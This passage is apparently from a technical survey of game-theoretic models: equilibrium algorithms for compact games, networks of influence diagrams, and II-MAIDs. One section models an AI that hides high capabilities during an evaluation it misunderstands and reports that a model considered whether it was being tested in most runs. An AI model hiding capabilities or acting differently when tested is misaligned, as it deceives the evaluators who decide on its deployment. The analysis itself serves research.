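3. To find each cut, treat the weights as the rates at which players would switch between actions, and give each player a mixed strategy that this switching leaves unchanged. The weighted gains then average exactly 0, so the centre can't satisfy all the constraints.
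4. After polynomially many cuts, the ellipsoid is too small to contain a solution. Some mixture of the strategies from step 3 is then a correlated equilibrium, and a small linear program finds it.

Like the reduction to two players, the method needs few strategies per player and a fast way to compute expected payoffs. It therefore runs in polynomial time on graphical games and basic AGGs, where finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete.

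Noah Stein, Pablo Parrilo and Asuman Ozdaglar later found that rounding errors can stop the algorithm from reaching an exact correlated equilibrium. Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2013) fix this problem in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games* by changing step 3. They go through the players one at a time and replace each mixed strategy with a single action, always choosing one that keeps the average at 0 or above. The result is one combination of actions whose constraint is violated, so the cut comes from an actual constraint instead of an average of many. The revised algorithm returns an exact equilibrium that mixes a polynomial number of action combinations.

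Games with several moves usually violate the first requirement, because the number of pure strategies grows exponentially with the number of information sets. Correlated equilibria can then lose their advantage. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) considers games in which each player chooses a point in a region defined by linear inequalities. It proves that finding even an approximate correlated equilibrium in these games is PPAD-complete, at least if the answer has to be a list of polynomially many strategy profiles. Game trees are a special case of these games, and the November 2026 version of *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) lists the problem for them as open.

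The mediator can avoid the difficulty by revealing each recommendation only when the player has to move. Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges proposed this idea for game trees, and *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* adapts it to MAIDs. Its example is a job market in which an applicant, who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, sends one of two free signals. The firm earns 10 from hiring a hard worker, 0 from hiring a lazy one and 6 from hiring nobody. Being hired is worth 4 to a hard worker and 6 to a lazy one.

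If the mediator reveals each player's whole plan in advance, the applicant can always send whichever signal leads to a job, so the signals mean nothing and the firm never hires. If the mediator staggers its recommendations, it can pick a random password and reveal it only to applicants who turn out to be hard-working. The firm hires anyone who gives the password, which lazy applicants guess half the time. The applicant then expects 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 6 = 3.5 instead of 0, and the firm 6.5 instead of 6. Fox and colleagues prove that one can find such an equilibrium in polynomial time if the MAID's treewidth is bounded and each agent remembers enough.

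### When the payoffs themselves are hard to compute

A format can be so compact that even checking a proposed equilibrium is impractical. Schoenebeck and Vadhan study circuit games in *The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games*. In these games, a logical circuit computes the payoffs from the players' choices. If two players each choose a string of 100 zeros and ones, a circuit with a few thousand gates can describe a payoff table with 2²⁰⁰ cells.

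Verifying a pure equilibrium of this game requires ruling out 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 deviations for each player. Whether one exists is therefore a question of the form "is there a pair of strings such that every other string is no better?" Schoenebeck and Vadhan prove that this question is complete for the class of questions of that form, which is one level above NP. In graphical games, by contrast, one can check an equilibrium quickly by looking at one payoff table at a time.

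MAIDs lie between these extremes. Once the decision rules are fixed, a MAID is a Bayesian network, and computing probabilities in a Bayesian network can be as hard as counting the solutions of a formula. Take 50 fair coins as chance variables, and a formula with 200 clauses about how they land. Add a variable for each clause, which checks three coins, and a chain of variables that records whether all the clauses so far hold. If an agent gets 1 when they all do, the agent's expected payoff is

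(number of coin patterns that satisfy the formula) / 2⁵⁰

The MAID needs only about 2,500 numbers, but no known general method computes this payoff in polynomial time. Deciding whether more than half of the patterns satisfy a formula is complete for the complexity class PP, which contains NP.

Treewidth matters here too. For a MAID, one first joins all the parents of each variable to one another and ignores the direction of the arrows. Standard methods then compute expected payoffs in time exponential in the treewidth of the resulting graph, so they are fast for graphs that resemble trees. Fox and colleagues obtain the following results, assuming that no variable has many parents:

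| Question about a MAID | In general | With bounded treewidth |
|---|---|---|
| Can an agent get more than a given payoff against the others' rules? | NP^PP-complete | NP-complete |
| Is a given set of decision rules an equilibrium? | coNP^PP-complete | coNP-complete |

NP^PP means that one can guess a strategy and then check it with a subroutine for counting problems. The prefix "co" means that the "no" answers have short proofs, and here such a proof is a deviation that benefits some agent.

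Bounded treewidth does not make either question easy, because an agent with many decisions has exponentially many plans to compare. The first question becomes tractable if the agent also has only a few decisions. With perfect recall, a limit on the number of parents also limits the number of decisions, because each decision has all of the agent's earlier decisions as parents.

When agents are forgetful, an equilibrium in decision rules may not even exist. Fox and colleagues imagine Bob playing Matching Pennies against Alice. He has to submit his move in advance and confirm it on the day, by which time he has forgotten it. If the two moves disagree, he loses. Randomising separately at each stage risks a mismatch, so his best response to any strategy of Alice's is to play one side of the coin with certainty at both stages, but Alice can beat any fixed choice. An equilibrium does exist if Bob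 can toss a coin once before the game to choose a plan for both stages.

Deciding whether a MAID has an equilibrium in decision rules is NEXPTIME-hard, even without chance variables. NEXPTIME is like NP but allows exponentially long proofs, and some of its problems provably take more than polynomial time. So no polynomial-time algorithm can answer this question for every MAID, even if P = NP. An equilibrium in mixed strategies always exists, but finding one is PPAD-hard.

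Equilibria are easier to compute in MAIDs whose relevance graph has no cycles, such as Tree Killer. These MAIDs always have a pure equilibrium, and Fox and colleagues prove that an algorithm can find one in polynomial time if no decision has many parents and best responses are easy to compute. When the relevance graph has cycles, Koller and Milch's divide-and-conquer algorithm still needs a solver for each component.

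### The continuation method

In 2006, Blum and colleagues published a solver that exploits structure inside components. It extends the Govindan–Wilson method, which adds bonuses to the payoffs until one equilibrium is obvious and then follows that equilibrium as the bonuses shrink.

The couple and the two films provide a small example. Suppose that the wife gets a bonus of 4λ for going to *Lethal Weapon* and the husband gets 5λ for going to *Wondrous Love*. The path starts at λ = 1:

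- At λ = 1, the bonuses outweigh everything else, so each goes to their own favourite, alone.
- As λ falls, nothing changes until it reaches 1/4. The wife's bonus is then worth 1, exactly what she would get from joining her husband.
- With λ still at 1/4, her probability of going to *Lethal Weapon* falls from 1 to 0. The husband still prefers *Wondrous Love* throughout.
- λ then falls to 0 with both at *Wondrous Love*, which is an equilibrium of the original game.

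A different set of bonuses could have led to another equilibrium. In larger games the path curves, and λ may rise again for a while before falling. To follow it, the algorithm must repeatedly compute the Jacobian, a table of how fast each action's expected payoff changes with each probability in the other players' strategies. The structure of the game helps with this computation.

In the ring of ten shops with three products each, the second shop affects the first in only 20 of the 90 ordered pairs of different shops. The rates of change for the other 70 pairs are zero. A normal-form program computes each rate by summing over the 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations of actions of the remaining eight shops. With the graphical game, each nonzero rate requires a sum over only the three actions of the first shop's other neighbour.

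For MAIDs, Blum and colleagues compute the Jacobian with inference methods for Bayesian networks. These methods can use the independencies between variables even if all the decisions rely on one another, and Blum and colleagues describe their algorithm as the first to exploit this fine-grained structure. The graphical-game version was also the first efficient algorithm for exact equilibria on graphs of any shape, where "efficient" refers to the computation time per step, not the length of the path.

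In the experiments, the graphical-game version ran about as fast as earlier approximate algorithms, and often faster, although it computes exact equilibria. The MAID version solved much larger games than previous methods. These results are for particular families of games and don't contradict the hardness theorems, which concern the worst case.

Gambit remains the main general-purpose software for finding equilibria. It accepts tables, trees and action-graph games, and its implementation of the Govindan–Wilson method is based on code by Ben Blum and Christian Shelton. PyCID, a Python library by Fox and others, lets users build MAIDs, draw their relevance graphs and look for equilibria. For large game trees, researchers often use OpenSpiel, a DeepMind library with many algorithms that learn approximate equilibria through repeated play.

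## Networks of influence diagrams: agents with different models of the game

A MAID describes a single game. Its equilibria predict what agents will do only if every agent knows that game, knows that the others know it, and so on. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) point out in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* that this assumption excludes agents with mistaken beliefs about the world or about each other.

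Tree Killer shows how one agent's mistaken belief can mislead another agent who doesn't know about it. In the game's equilibrium, Alice poisons the tree, Bob calls a tree doctor only if the tree gets sick, and Alice builds her patio only if the doctor comes. Suppose Bob wrongly believes that tree doctors are useless, and Alice doesn't know this. Bob never calls one. Alice takes the doctor's absence as a sign that the tree is healthy, so she doesn't build. But the poisoned tree dies with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so building would have been worth 10 × 0.72 − 2 × 0.28 = 6.64 to her. The MAID has only one probability table for the tree's death, so it can't also represent Bob's mistaken belief.

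Networks of influence diagrams (NIDs) represent each version of the game with its own MAID. Gal and Pfeffer (2003) proposed them in *A Language for Opponent Modeling in Repeated Games* for agents who may be partly irrational, use incorrect models, or be unsure how their opponents make decisions.

### Models that refer to other models

Gal and Pfeffer (2008), in *Networks of Influence Diagrams*, define a NID as a directed graph in which each node, called a block, is a complete MAID. Each block represents a version of the game that some agent may have in mind. The top-level block usually represents reality as the modeller sees it, though it can represent one agent's view.

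An extra kind of chance variable links the blocks. For an agent β and a decision D, the possible values of the variable Mod[β, D] are blocks. If its value is block L, then β believes that the owner of D uses L to make that decision. The probability of each value represents how strongly β believes in that possibility.

The decision D must also appear in L. If D is a decision in L, β expects D's owner to work out the best choice within L. If D is a chance variable in L, β expects the owner to follow a fixed rule. Blocks can have their own Mod variables that point to further blocks or back to earlier ones.

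### A disagreement about a runner

One of Gal and Pfeffer's examples comes from baseball. Alice's team is batting, and she can tell a runner to steal a base, which means running for the next base during a pitch. At the same moment, Bob can order a pitch-out, a throw that makes it easier to catch a stealing runner but leaves Bob worse off if the runner stays put. Bob's team catches a slow runner 80% of the time with a pitch-out and 60% without one. For a fast runner, the figures are 40% and 20%.

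Whatever one manager gains, the other loses. If Alice's team is ahead, a successful steal is worth 110 to her, and a failed one costs her 60 after a pitch-out and 80 otherwise. Stealing with a slow runner against a pitch-out is therefore worth 0.2 × 110 − 0.8 × 60 = −26. The other payoffs to Alice are:

| | Slow runner, pitch-out | Slow runner, no pitch-out | Fast runner, pitch-out | Fast runner, no pitch-out |
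|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal | −26 | −4 | 42 | 72 |
| Stay | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Bob believes the runner is slow, but thinks there is an 80% chance that Alice believes the runner is fast. The NID has two blocks, which differ only in the runner's speed. The runner is slow in the top-level block and fast in block L. In the top-level block, Mod[Bob, Steal] equals L with probability 0.8 and the top-level block with probability 0.2.

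In block L, stealing is better for Alice whatever Bob does. In the top-level block, staying is always better. Bob therefore expects a steal with probability 0.8, and compares

- pitch-out: 0.8 × 26 − 0.2 × 10 = 18.8
- no pitch-out: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.2

The predicted play is that Bob orders a pitch-out and Alice's runner stays put, which costs Bob 10. If both managers knew that they agreed about the runner, he would not pitch out and would lose nothing. Bob is right about the runner, so the loss comes entirely from his mistake about Alice's beliefs. (Gal and Pfeffer print the opposite prediction, that Bob doesn't pitch out, but this doesn't follow from their own tables. Several of their other printed solutions have the same problem.)

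Mod variables can also depend on other variables, which is useful if an agent suspects others of working together. In another example, Alice, Bob and Carol elect one of themselves as chair, and Alice, the incumbent, wins any tie. She gets 2 for winning, or 1 if she loses but voted for the winner. She thinks there is a 0.3 probability that Bob and Carol have agreed to elect Bob, a 0.5 probability that they have agreed to elect Carol, and a 0.2 probability that they have no agreement. Whoever agreed to vote for the other breaks the agreement with probability 0.1. Anyone who breaks an agreement, or has none, votes for themselves.

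A single variable for the agreement influences Alice's Mod variables for both Bob's vote and Carol's. Voting for Carol is then worth 0.73 to Alice, voting for herself 0.56, and voting for Bob 0.55. If she kept the same probabilities for each person's vote but treated the votes as independent, she would overestimate the chance of a draw. Voting for herself would then seem worth 1.05, and voting for Carol 0.85.

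### What agents should do and what they actually do

A NID equilibrium specifies two strategies for each decision in each block. The best-response strategy is the best one given the agent's beliefs in that block. The actually played strategy allows for the possibility that the agent will use some other model. If the owner of a decision in block K uses block L with probability m_L, then

playedₖ = mₖ × bestₖ + Σ_L≠K m_L × played_L

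An agent chooses its best response based on what it expects others to actually play. For example, suppose there is a second pitch, and Bob thinks there is a 30% chance that he will give in to pressure and order a pitch-out. If everyone knows the runner is slow, Alice won't steal, and Bob's best response is never to pitch out. He actually pitches out with probability 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3.

Agents can also plan around their own future mistakes. Gal and Pfeffer describe a toothpaste company that decides whether to advertise and then whether to increase production. Advertising raises the probability of high sales from 0.5 to 0.7, but the executives know that it would also make them overconfident and lead them to estimate the probability at 0.9. The Mod variable for production therefore depends on the advertising decision. If the company advertises, the variable points to a "bias" block in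 which high sales have probability 0.9.

With the payoffs in the paper, this bias does no harm, because increasing production after advertising is the best choice anyway. It is worth 0.7 × 70 − 0.3 × 70 = 28, compared with 23 for keeping production the same. The example works as intended if the loss from increasing production after advertising, when sales turn out low, is 120 instead of 70:

| Plan | Expected profit |
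|---|---|
| Advertise, keep production the same | 23 |
| Don't advertise, keep production the same | 15 |
| Advertise, increase production | 13 |

The best plan is to advertise and keep production the same. But once the executives have advertised, increasing production will seem to be worth 0.9 × 70 − 0.1 × 120 = 51, and keeping it the same only 41. They would therefore increase production and end up with 13, so they do better not to advertise. A MAID could make the same prediction by turning the second decision into a chance variable, but it would no longer show the best choice for that decision.

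### Converting a NID to a MAID

To find a NID equilibrium, one converts the NID to a MAID and solves that. The conversion works as follows:

1. Copy every block. Variables downstream of a decision get a separate copy for each agent, because agents who expect different actions also expect different consequences.
2. Replace each decision with a best-response decision, which has the same options and observations.
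3. For each decision, add a chance variable for the action its owner actually takes and one for the action each other agent expects.
4. Use the Mod variables as switches. If an owner's Mod variable points to the current block, the owner plays the best response. If another agent's Mod variable does so, that agent expects whatever the owner actually plays there. If a Mod variable points to a different block, it copies the owner's action from that block.

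In the baseball example, the variable for the action Bob expects from Alice copies her action from block L with probability 0.8 and from the top-level block with probability 0.2.

The resulting MAID can be hard to read. In another version of the baseball story, experts publicly advise Alice to steal and Bob to pitch out, and each manager thinks there is a 70% chance that the other will follow the advice. The MAID converted from this NID has 21 nodes, compared with six in the basic baseball MAID.

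Gal and Pfeffer bound the size of the MAID by the product of the size of one block, the number of blocks and the number of agents. This bound holds for the number of nodes, but not for the size of the tables. With ten candidate blocks and three actions, a switch has 10 × 3¹⁰ = 590,490 combinations of parent values, so one has to store it as a rule instead of a table.

The conversion also needs a convention that the paper doesn't state. An agent in a MAID maximises the sum of all its utility variables, so without such a convention, Alice, when deciding in block L, would also take account of her payoffs in the top-level block, which she doesn't believe in. Treating each combination of agent and block as a separate player with its own payoff can avoid this.

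### Circular beliefs

Gal and Pfeffer also consider managers who reason about each other without end. In the top-level block, Bob believes that the runner is slow and is certain that Alice uses block L. In block L, Alice believes that the runner is fast and is certain that Bob uses the top-level block. Two blocks with an arrow in each direction can represent this infinite chain of beliefs about beliefs.

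The converted MAID has no cycle, because the move Alice expects from Bob affects her payoff but she does not observe it before choosing. The relevance graph does have a cycle, because her decision in L and his in the top-level block rely on each other. An algorithm therefore has to solve for both decisions together, as in a game with simultaneous moves.

With the numbers above, Alice steals in block L and Bob pitches out in the top-level block. Alice expects to gain 42 and Bob expects to gain 26. One side's gain is the other's loss in this game, so both can expect to win only because they disagree about the runner.

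These beliefs can't come from a common prior, since each manager is certain of something the other considers impossible, and neither has any private evidence. Gal and Pfeffer explicitly drop the common prior assumption, although Foxabbott and colleagues describe NIDs as making it.

A network may not contain a cycle in which an agent copies its action in block K from block L and the same action in block L from block K, because neither block would then determine what the agent does. Gal and Pfeffer prove that without such self-references, the converted MAID never has a cycle.

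The proof has a gap because it relies on an unstated assumption that the moves come in the same order in every block. Suppose Alice and Bob each believe that they will see the other's move before choosing, and each knows what the other believes. In the converted MAID, their choices then depend on each other. The conversion can therefore fail when agents disagree about who moves first.

### Are NIDs equivalent to Bayesian games?

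Gal and Pfeffer claim that NIDs can represent exactly the same situations as Bayesian games. They prove that any Bayesian game can be represented as an NID by constructing a block for each type a player might have. In the block for one of Alice's types, a chance variable represents the other players' types, distributed according to that type's beliefs, and Alice's Mod variables point to the corresponding blocks. The best responses in the NID are the strategies of a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, and the NID's size is proportional to that of the Bayesian game.

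In the other direction, Gal and Pfeffer convert the NID to a MAID, then to a game tree, and finally to a table. The table counts as a Bayesian game in which every player has only one type. This equivalence is weak because the types no longer represent anyone's beliefs. The tree can also be exponentially larger than the MAID, and the table exponentially larger than the tree. Gal and Pfeffer acknowledge that more compact conversions may exist. In the baseball example, one could give each manager a type for each block, which takes only a few small tables.

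Their formal definition of equivalence also requires agents to play their best responses, so it doesn't cover the toothpaste executives. A Bayesian game could reproduce the executives' behaviour with a type whose payoffs make increasing production optimal, but it would no longer distinguish what they should do from what they do. An earlier paper on NIDs, *Reasoning about rationality and beliefs* (2004), claimed that they are strictly more expressive than Bayesian games. That is reasonable only if expressiveness includes this distinction as well as the predicted behaviour.

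The claim that NIDs can be exponentially smaller than Bayesian games is correct when the Bayesian games are stored as full tables. With ten players who have two types and two actions each, the payoff tables contain about 10.5 million numbers (10 × 2¹⁰ × 2¹⁰). If the types are independent, and each payoff depends only on the player's own type and action and the actions of two neighbours, a NID with a single block needs only 180 numbers.

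But a NID with a single block is a MAID, so the compactness comes from the MAID rather than from the network of blocks. Bayesian action-graph games also represent this kind of structure compactly. Using several blocks can even add redundancy, since each block is a complete MAID. For example, the two baseball blocks differ in only one table.

Gal and Pfeffer also argue that NIDs are easier to understand than Bayesian games. In a Bayesian game about poker, a player's type combines the cards they hold with their beliefs about how often the opponent bluffs. A NID represents the cards as variables the player observes and the beliefs as blocks. A Bayesian game could also give one of Alice's types a payoff of 42 for stealing against a pitch-out and another type −26, but it would not show whether the types disagree about the runner's speed or have different preferences. This is a good reason to build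 a model as a NID, though Gal and Pfeffer did not test whether people find NIDs easier to use.

### The rock-paper-scissors experiment

Gal and Pfeffer tested NIDs on repeated rock-paper-scissors. The only equilibrium of a single round is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3. This strategy breaks even on average against any opponent, so winning requires predicting what the opponent will do.

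The opponents were the top ten programs from the first international programming competition for the game. The winner, Iocaine Powder by Dan Egnor, also inspired the NID player. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, explain that Iocaine Powder makes several predictions of the opponent's next move, derives six strategies from each, and plays whichever strategy would have done best so far. Some of these strategies are meant for opponents trying to outguess it.

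In Gal and Pfeffer's NID, Bob is the NID player and Alice is the opponent. A predictor P uses past moves to estimate what Alice will do next. The blocks contain increasingly elaborate responses to this prediction:

| Block | Reasoning | Move if P predicts rock |
|---|---|---|
| Automaton | Alice plays what P predicts | Rock |
| B1 | Bob beats Alice's move in Automaton | Paper |
| A1 | Alice beats Bob's move in B1 | Scissors |
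| B2 | Bob beats Alice's move in A1 | Rock |
| A2 | Alice beats Bob's move in B2 | Paper |

In the top-level block, Bob assigns probabilities to the three models of Alice: Automaton, A1 and A2. If P predicts rock and these probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, he expects Alice to play rock, scissors and paper with those respective probabilities. His expected payoff is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 for paper, 0.1 for rock and −0.3 for scissors, so he plays paper. More levels are unnecessary because the three models already cover all three moves.

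Bob starts with random probabilities for the models and the predictor. After each round he updates them with a version of expectation–maximisation, a standard method for estimating probabilities that depend on something unobserved, here the model Alice is using. He then plays the best response to the new estimates.

The NID player played 10 matches of 3,000 rounds against each opponent, scoring 1 for each round won and −1 for each round lost, and it won every match. The paper charts its average margin against each opponent on a scale that ends at 400 points, or about 0.13 points per round. It did best against three programs that made definite predictions from patterns in past play, without allowing for the possibility that their opponent might be modelling them.

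Gal and Pfeffer, however, limited the opponents to the last 100 rounds of history, to make the comparison fairer to the NID player, which used only four. They also stopped Iocaine Powder from switching to equilibrium play when it was losing, because the switch would have hidden the reasoning they wanted the NID player to learn. The NID player therefore beat only a weakened version of the program that won the competition.

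Gal and Pfeffer conclude that the NID player inferred its opponents' level of reasoning. Winning does not establish this, because the three models can fit any habit of playing a particular move relative to the prediction. An opponent who always plays scissors when P predicts rock, paper when it predicts scissors and rock when it predicts paper can't be distinguished from someone reasoning as in A1. The paper doesn't include a comparison with a player that used the same predictor but no nested models, which would have shown how much the models contributed.

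It is also unclear how the NID player would do against someone who set out to exploit it. Lanctot and colleagues measure a player's average score against 43 competition programs and its loss to the program that does best against it. The full version of Iocaine Powder averages 255 points per 1,000 rounds and loses only 5 to its most successful opponent. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, use the same measures for strategies that the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote as code. The version with the highest average score gained 160 points on average but lost 38 to its most successful opponent. Gal and Pfeffer give no comparable figures for the NID player.

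### Where the candidate models come from

The modeller has to supply the blocks. In the experiment, learning changed the probabilities of the three models of Alice but could not add a fourth. Three models were enough for a game with three moves, but in a larger game an opponent might reason in a way that none of the candidate models captures. Listing every possibility quickly becomes impractical. If an agent might hold any combination of opinions about ten yes-or-no facts, a full list needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 blocks.

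Agents with mistaken models may also see things they thought impossible. Suppose Bob is certain that Alice is using a model in which she never steals, and then sees her steal on the first pitch. His model gave the steal probability zero, so he can't use it to predict what she will do on the second pitch, and a NID equilibrium allows him to react in any way.

An agent may also be unaware that some move exists. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (2007) notes that Gal and Pfeffer did not try to represent this, and suggests that NIDs could do so with extra consistency requirements.

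A NID equilibrium has to specify a strategy for every agent in every block. If there are several equilibria, as when the couple choose between two films, the NID doesn't determine which one the agents expect. An agent that only wants to make its own decision may not need a full equilibrium. According to the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), interactive influence diagrams are designed for that case and represent the other agents' decisions as chance variables.

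## Other representations of mistaken and higher-order beliefs

Networks of influence diagrams are one of several ways to model agents who disagree about the game. Most of the alternatives build on Harsanyi's Bayesian games, in which a player's type includes all of the player's private information and beliefs about the other players' types.

### Types and the common prior

Suppose Alice knows whether her baseball runner is fast or slow, while Bob has only a scout's report, which is right 80% of the time. Alice's type is the runner's speed, and Bob's type is the report. If fast and slow runners are equally common, the types have these joint probabilities:

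| | Report: fast | Report: slow |
|---|---|---|
| Runner is fast | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Runner is slow | 0.1 | 0.4 |

This table is the common prior. *Bayesian Games*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, explains that players get their beliefs by conditioning the common prior on their private signals. Any disagreement between Alice and Bob therefore comes from different evidence. If the report is "slow", Bob believes with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 that the runner is slow. If the runner is fast, Alice believes with probability 0.8 that Bob's report is "fast".

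If Alice thinks the scout is right only 60% of the time and Bob still thinks 80%, no table can produce both sets of beliefs. The product of the table's two probabilities for correct reports, divided by the product of its two for incorrect reports, must be (0.8/0.2)² = 16 to match Bob's beliefs and (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25 to match Alice's. A common prior exists only if the two numbers are equal, which would be a coincidence if each manager's beliefs were chosen separately.

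Without a common prior, players can knowingly bet against each other. If Alice pays Bob 3 when the scout is right and Bob pays Alice 7 when the scout is wrong, each expects to gain 1. The players also don't agree on a probability distribution from which chance could draw the types, so the situation can't be turned into a single game tree that they all accept. The analysis has to start after the players have formed their beliefs, which game theorists call the interim stage.

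### An AI agent under evaluation

Foxabbott and colleagues extend MAIDs to this setting with incomplete-information MAIDs (II-MAIDs). An II-MAID is a set of "subjective MAIDs", one of which describes reality. Each subjective MAID consists of an ordinary MAID and, for each agent, a probability distribution over the set. Agents must be certain of their own beliefs, so they can give positive probability only to subjective MAIDs in which they hold those same beliefs.

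Their example is an AI agent that misunderstands a test. The AI has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise. It knows which, and chooses whether to show high or low capabilities. A human then decides whether to deploy it. The AI gets 1 if deployed and −1 if not, and the human gets 0 for not deploying it. The human is testing for honesty, but the AI believes that the test is for dangerous capabilities:

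| | Honesty test (real) | Capability test (the AI's belief) |
|---|---|---|
| What the human sees | The AI's capabilities and what it shows | Only what it shows |
| Human's payoff for deploying | 1 if the AI is honest, −5 if not | 1 if capabilities are low, −5 if high |

Two subjective MAIDs are enough to represent a case where a human is testing an AI's honesty but the AI thinks the human is testing its capabilities. In the honesty-test MAID, the human is certain that this MAID is correct, while the AI is certain that the capability-test MAID is correct. In the capability-test MAID, both are certain that the capability-test MAID is correct. Because each MAID specifies both agents' beliefs about which MAID is correct, the two together define beliefs about beliefs to any depth. For example, in the honesty test, the human knows that the AI thinks the human is testing capabilities.

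Today's models consider whether they are being tested. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs in one pre-deployment test, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Foxabbott and colleagues argue that the beliefs in their example can't come from a common prior, because the AI is certain that the real situation is impossible. (The condition they print does allow a prior that is certain of the capability test. One has to add that the prior can't rule out what is actually true.)

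### Equivalence with game trees

Foxabbott and colleagues state that II-MAIDs are equivalent to extensive-form games with incomplete information at the interim stage. To convert an II-MAID, one turns each MAID into a game tree and copies the agents' beliefs across. The reverse conversion works the same way. By their theorem, strategies in the two formats correspond, apart from differences in situations that never arise, and each agent expects the same payoff in both, given its own beliefs. An II-MAID therefore has a Nash equilibrium if it is finite and the agents have perfect recall.

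The theorem seems to need an extra condition. In an II-MAID, an agent has one decision rule for each combination of observations and options, whichever subjective MAID it is in. In the earlier baseball example, the runner is slow and Alice knows it, but Bob thinks there is an 80% chance that she believes the runner is fast. She observes nothing and has the same two options either way, so the real Alice and the Alice that Bob imagines must follow the same rule. The real Alice never steals with a slow runner, so in equilibrium Bob expects no steal and doesn't pitch out, whereas in the NID he expects a steal with probability 0.8 and pitches out.

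The game trees avoid this problem because their information sets also include the agent's beliefs. The evaluation example avoids it because the human observes different things in the two tests.

### Why Nash equilibrium predicts so little

Foxabbott and colleagues also argue that Nash equilibrium is unrealistic for agents with inconsistent beliefs. Suppose the AI always shows low capabilities. In the honesty test, the human deploys it only if it is honest. In the capability test, the human deploys it at random. This is a Nash equilibrium because the human is certain that the capability test isn't real, and so expects to lose nothing by deploying at random in it. The AI, which believes the capability test is real, expects a payoff of 0 whatever capabilities it shows.

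But the AI also thinks that the human believes in the capability test. If so, the human should always deploy an AI that always shows low capabilities, since the expected value of doing so is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. In this equilibrium, the AI has no reason to expect a rational human to act randomly. One could equally assume that the human in the capability test deploys the AI only if it shows high capabilities, in which case the AI would always show high capabilities.

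A NID equilibrium excludes random deployment because it requires best responses in every block, including blocks that represent only what an agent believes. But it doesn't determine what the AI shows. If the AI always shows the same thing, whether high or low, the human learns nothing from it and does best to deploy.

### Recursive best responses

Foxabbott and colleagues' alternative starts from beliefs of finite depth. In a depth-0 subjective MAID, every agent but one follows a fixed rule, so the remaining agent faces an ordinary decision problem. In a depth-k subjective MAID, agents have beliefs only about subjective MAIDs of lower depth, including at least one of depth k − 1. The method solves the lowest level, replaces the agents' beliefs there with the resulting rules, and repeats this one level at a time up to the model of reality.

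For the evaluation, Foxabbott and colleagues use three levels and assume that the AI thinks the human expects it to be truthful:

1. In the capability test, a human who expects the truth deploys the AI only if it shows low capabilities.
2. The AI expects this, so it always shows low capabilities.
3. The real human expects that, but can see the AI's actual capabilities, and deploys it only if it is honest.

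The AI is therefore deployed if its capabilities are low, but if they are high, it hides them and is not deployed. It expects a payoff of 1 but gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average. If it had understood the test, it would have been honest and would always have been deployed.

The prediction depends on the assumption at the lowest level. If the AI thought the human expected it to show the opposite of its capabilities, the human in the capability test would deploy it only if it showed high capabilities. The AI would then always show high capabilities, and the real human would reject it 90% of the time.

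Foxabbott and colleagues' solution guarantees only that agents respond optimally to the beliefs they have in the model. The paper's claim that it guarantees common knowledge of rationality, meaning that everyone is rational, everyone knows this, and so on, is too strong. In the paper's own example, the AI thinks the human doesn't believe that the AI maximises its payoff.

It also requires "open-mindedness", which means that for any situation an agent may encounter, the agent must give positive probability to some subjective MAID that includes it. This avoids the problem NIDs have with events an agent had ruled out, but it doesn't specify how an agent should revise its beliefs when such an event occurs.

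### II-MAIDs and NIDs compared

The two formats can represent many of the same situations. An NID for the evaluation would also need two blocks, one for each test. The main differences are in how they attach beliefs to the game and how they predict behaviour:

| | NID | II-MAID |
|---|---|---|
| Where beliefs are stored | In chance variables, one per agent and decision | In a probability distribution for each agent |
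| Can beliefs depend on events in the game? | Yes, through arrows into those variables | Not directly |
| Common prior | Not needed | Not needed |
| Endless chains of beliefs | Blocks that point back to each other | Subjective MAIDs that refer to each other |
| Best choice and actual choice | Stored separately | Not distinguished |
| Overall graph | Yes, and it converts to a single MAID | None |
| Solution | Equilibrium with best responses in every block | Nash equilibrium, or recursive best responses if depth is finite |

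NIDs are therefore better suited to agents like the toothpaste executives, whose own decision changes their later beliefs. An II-MAID could imitate this by treating the executives' later selves as another agent. The advantage of II-MAIDs is that they directly represent what each agent believes, which can include uncertainty about the whole structure of the game.

### Belief graphs

In a Bayesian game with many types, it can be hard to see whose beliefs affect whose decisions. Dimitrios Antos and Avi Pfeffer proposed belief graphs in 2010 for Bayesian games without a common prior. A belief graph has a node for each type of each player and an arrow from one type to another if the first considers the second possible.

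In the evaluation example, the nodes are the AI, the real human and the human the AI imagines. The arrows are

real human → AI ⇄ imagined human

Predicting the AI's behaviour requires only the AI and the imagined human, because no arrows lead from them to the real human. Their two strategies must be solved for together, and the real human then faces a simple decision. The relevance graph of a MAID splits up a game in much the same way, but its arrows connect decisions, not types.

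Such shortcuts are useful because equilibria of Bayesian games are hard to compute, and even harder without a common prior, as Antos and Pfeffer point out in *Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games*. They suggest avoiding some of this computation by analysing the reasons an agent might have for a decision, such as signalling something to another agent.

### Modelling other agents over time

Interactive dynamic influence diagrams represent a decision problem from the viewpoint of a single agent that acts repeatedly and must decide what to do next. Doshi, Zeng and Chen, in *Graphical Models for Interactive POMDPs*, avoid equilibria because a game may have several, and because an equilibrium strategy may be a poor response to an agent that isn't following the same equilibrium.

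Their diagrams add a "model node" to an ordinary influence diagram. Its values are candidate models of the other agent, each with its own beliefs, preferences and view of how the world works. A special link updates these models from one time step to the next. The models are nested in levels:

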